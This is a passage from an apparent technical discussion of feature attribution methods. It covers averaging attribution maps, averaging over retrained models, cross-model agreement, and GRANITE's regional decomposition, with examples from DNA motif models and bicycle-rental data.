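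Averaging makes sense when the maps are noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as DeepLIFT scores from different shuffled copies of the sequence. An average of different quantities is hard to interpret. In the worked sequence, each GATA has a gradient and a removal effect of 0, an insertion effect of 2 and a share of 1. The average is 0.75, which doesn't correspond to the effect of any particular change to the sequence. If the weights in the average also vary between sequences, a score of 0.75 in one map may not mean the same as 0.75 in another.

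Averaging over retrained models is easier to defend. Caraker and colleagues recommend it for correlated features, and report that averaging at least 25 models reduced the chance of a reversed ranking below 1 percent. They also give a formula for the number of models needed,

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference in average importance between two features and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. The constant comes from accepting a 5 percent chance of the wrong order. If the difference is half as large as its variation, 11 models are enough. If the features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models will separate them, so the honest result is a tie.

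An attribution map averaged over retrained models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which suits someone studying biology, but it may be wrong about the one model that a hospital uses. Suppose that half of the retrained models use only motif A and the other half use only motif B. The average gives each motif 0.5, just as a Shapley map does for two redundant motifs within a single model. The separate maps distinguish these cases, since each motif scores 0 or 1 when the models rely on different motifs, and 0.5 in every map when each model treats the two as redundant.

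Thackshanaramana uses agreement between models to measure reliability instead of averaging their scores. For each case, the method averages the rank correlations between every pair of models that make the same prediction. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 34.1 percent when it was below 0.5. This is a reasonable way to judge whether an explanation would hold for a different model. It doesn't test whether the explanation is right, because the models can all share a redundancy that their removal maps all miss.

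Trusting only what every method highlights can discard most of what a model does. In the worked sequence, CACGTG is the only motif with a nonzero score in all four columns, and it accounts for 1 of the 8 units of output. Requiring agreement from only three of the four methods adds TGACTCA, CCAAT and GGAA, but still leaves out both copies of GATA. The result also depends on which methods are included. Adding SmoothGrad and another removal method would usually add two more methods that fail to highlight redundant motifs, without adding much information about the model.

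Herbinger and colleagues take a more careful approach than averaging conflicting scores. Their method, GRANITE, divides the data into regions within which the scores agree. In their model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₂ is equally often −1 and 1, X₁ has an insertion effect of 0 on average because its positive and negative effects cancel. Its removal effect is 3X₁X₂. Within the region where X₂ is 1, both effects are 3X₁.

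Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals, where the effect of the time of day depends on whether people are going to work. With gradient-boosted trees, the disagreement between insertion and removal effects fell to 30 percent of its original level with up to two regions, 12 percent with up to four and 4 percent with up to eight. The regions were easy to describe, such as working days and days off. They warn that a model whose effects change gradually may need many regions. They tested the method only on tabular data, and a DNA model with dozens of interacting motifs could easily need too many regions to read through.

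Agreement within a region can mislead when motifs are redundant. Suppose GRANITE divides a set of sequences according to whether they contain the second of two redundant motifs. Where the second motif is absent, every method gives the first one full credit. Where it is present, the output is already at its maximum, so insertion, removal and Shapley scores all give the first motif zero. The second motif also scores zero there because it never varies within the region. The methods therefore agree in scoring both motifs zero, even in sequences that contain both. Only the rule that divides the regions shows that the second motif matters, so a report has to include that rule alongside the scores.
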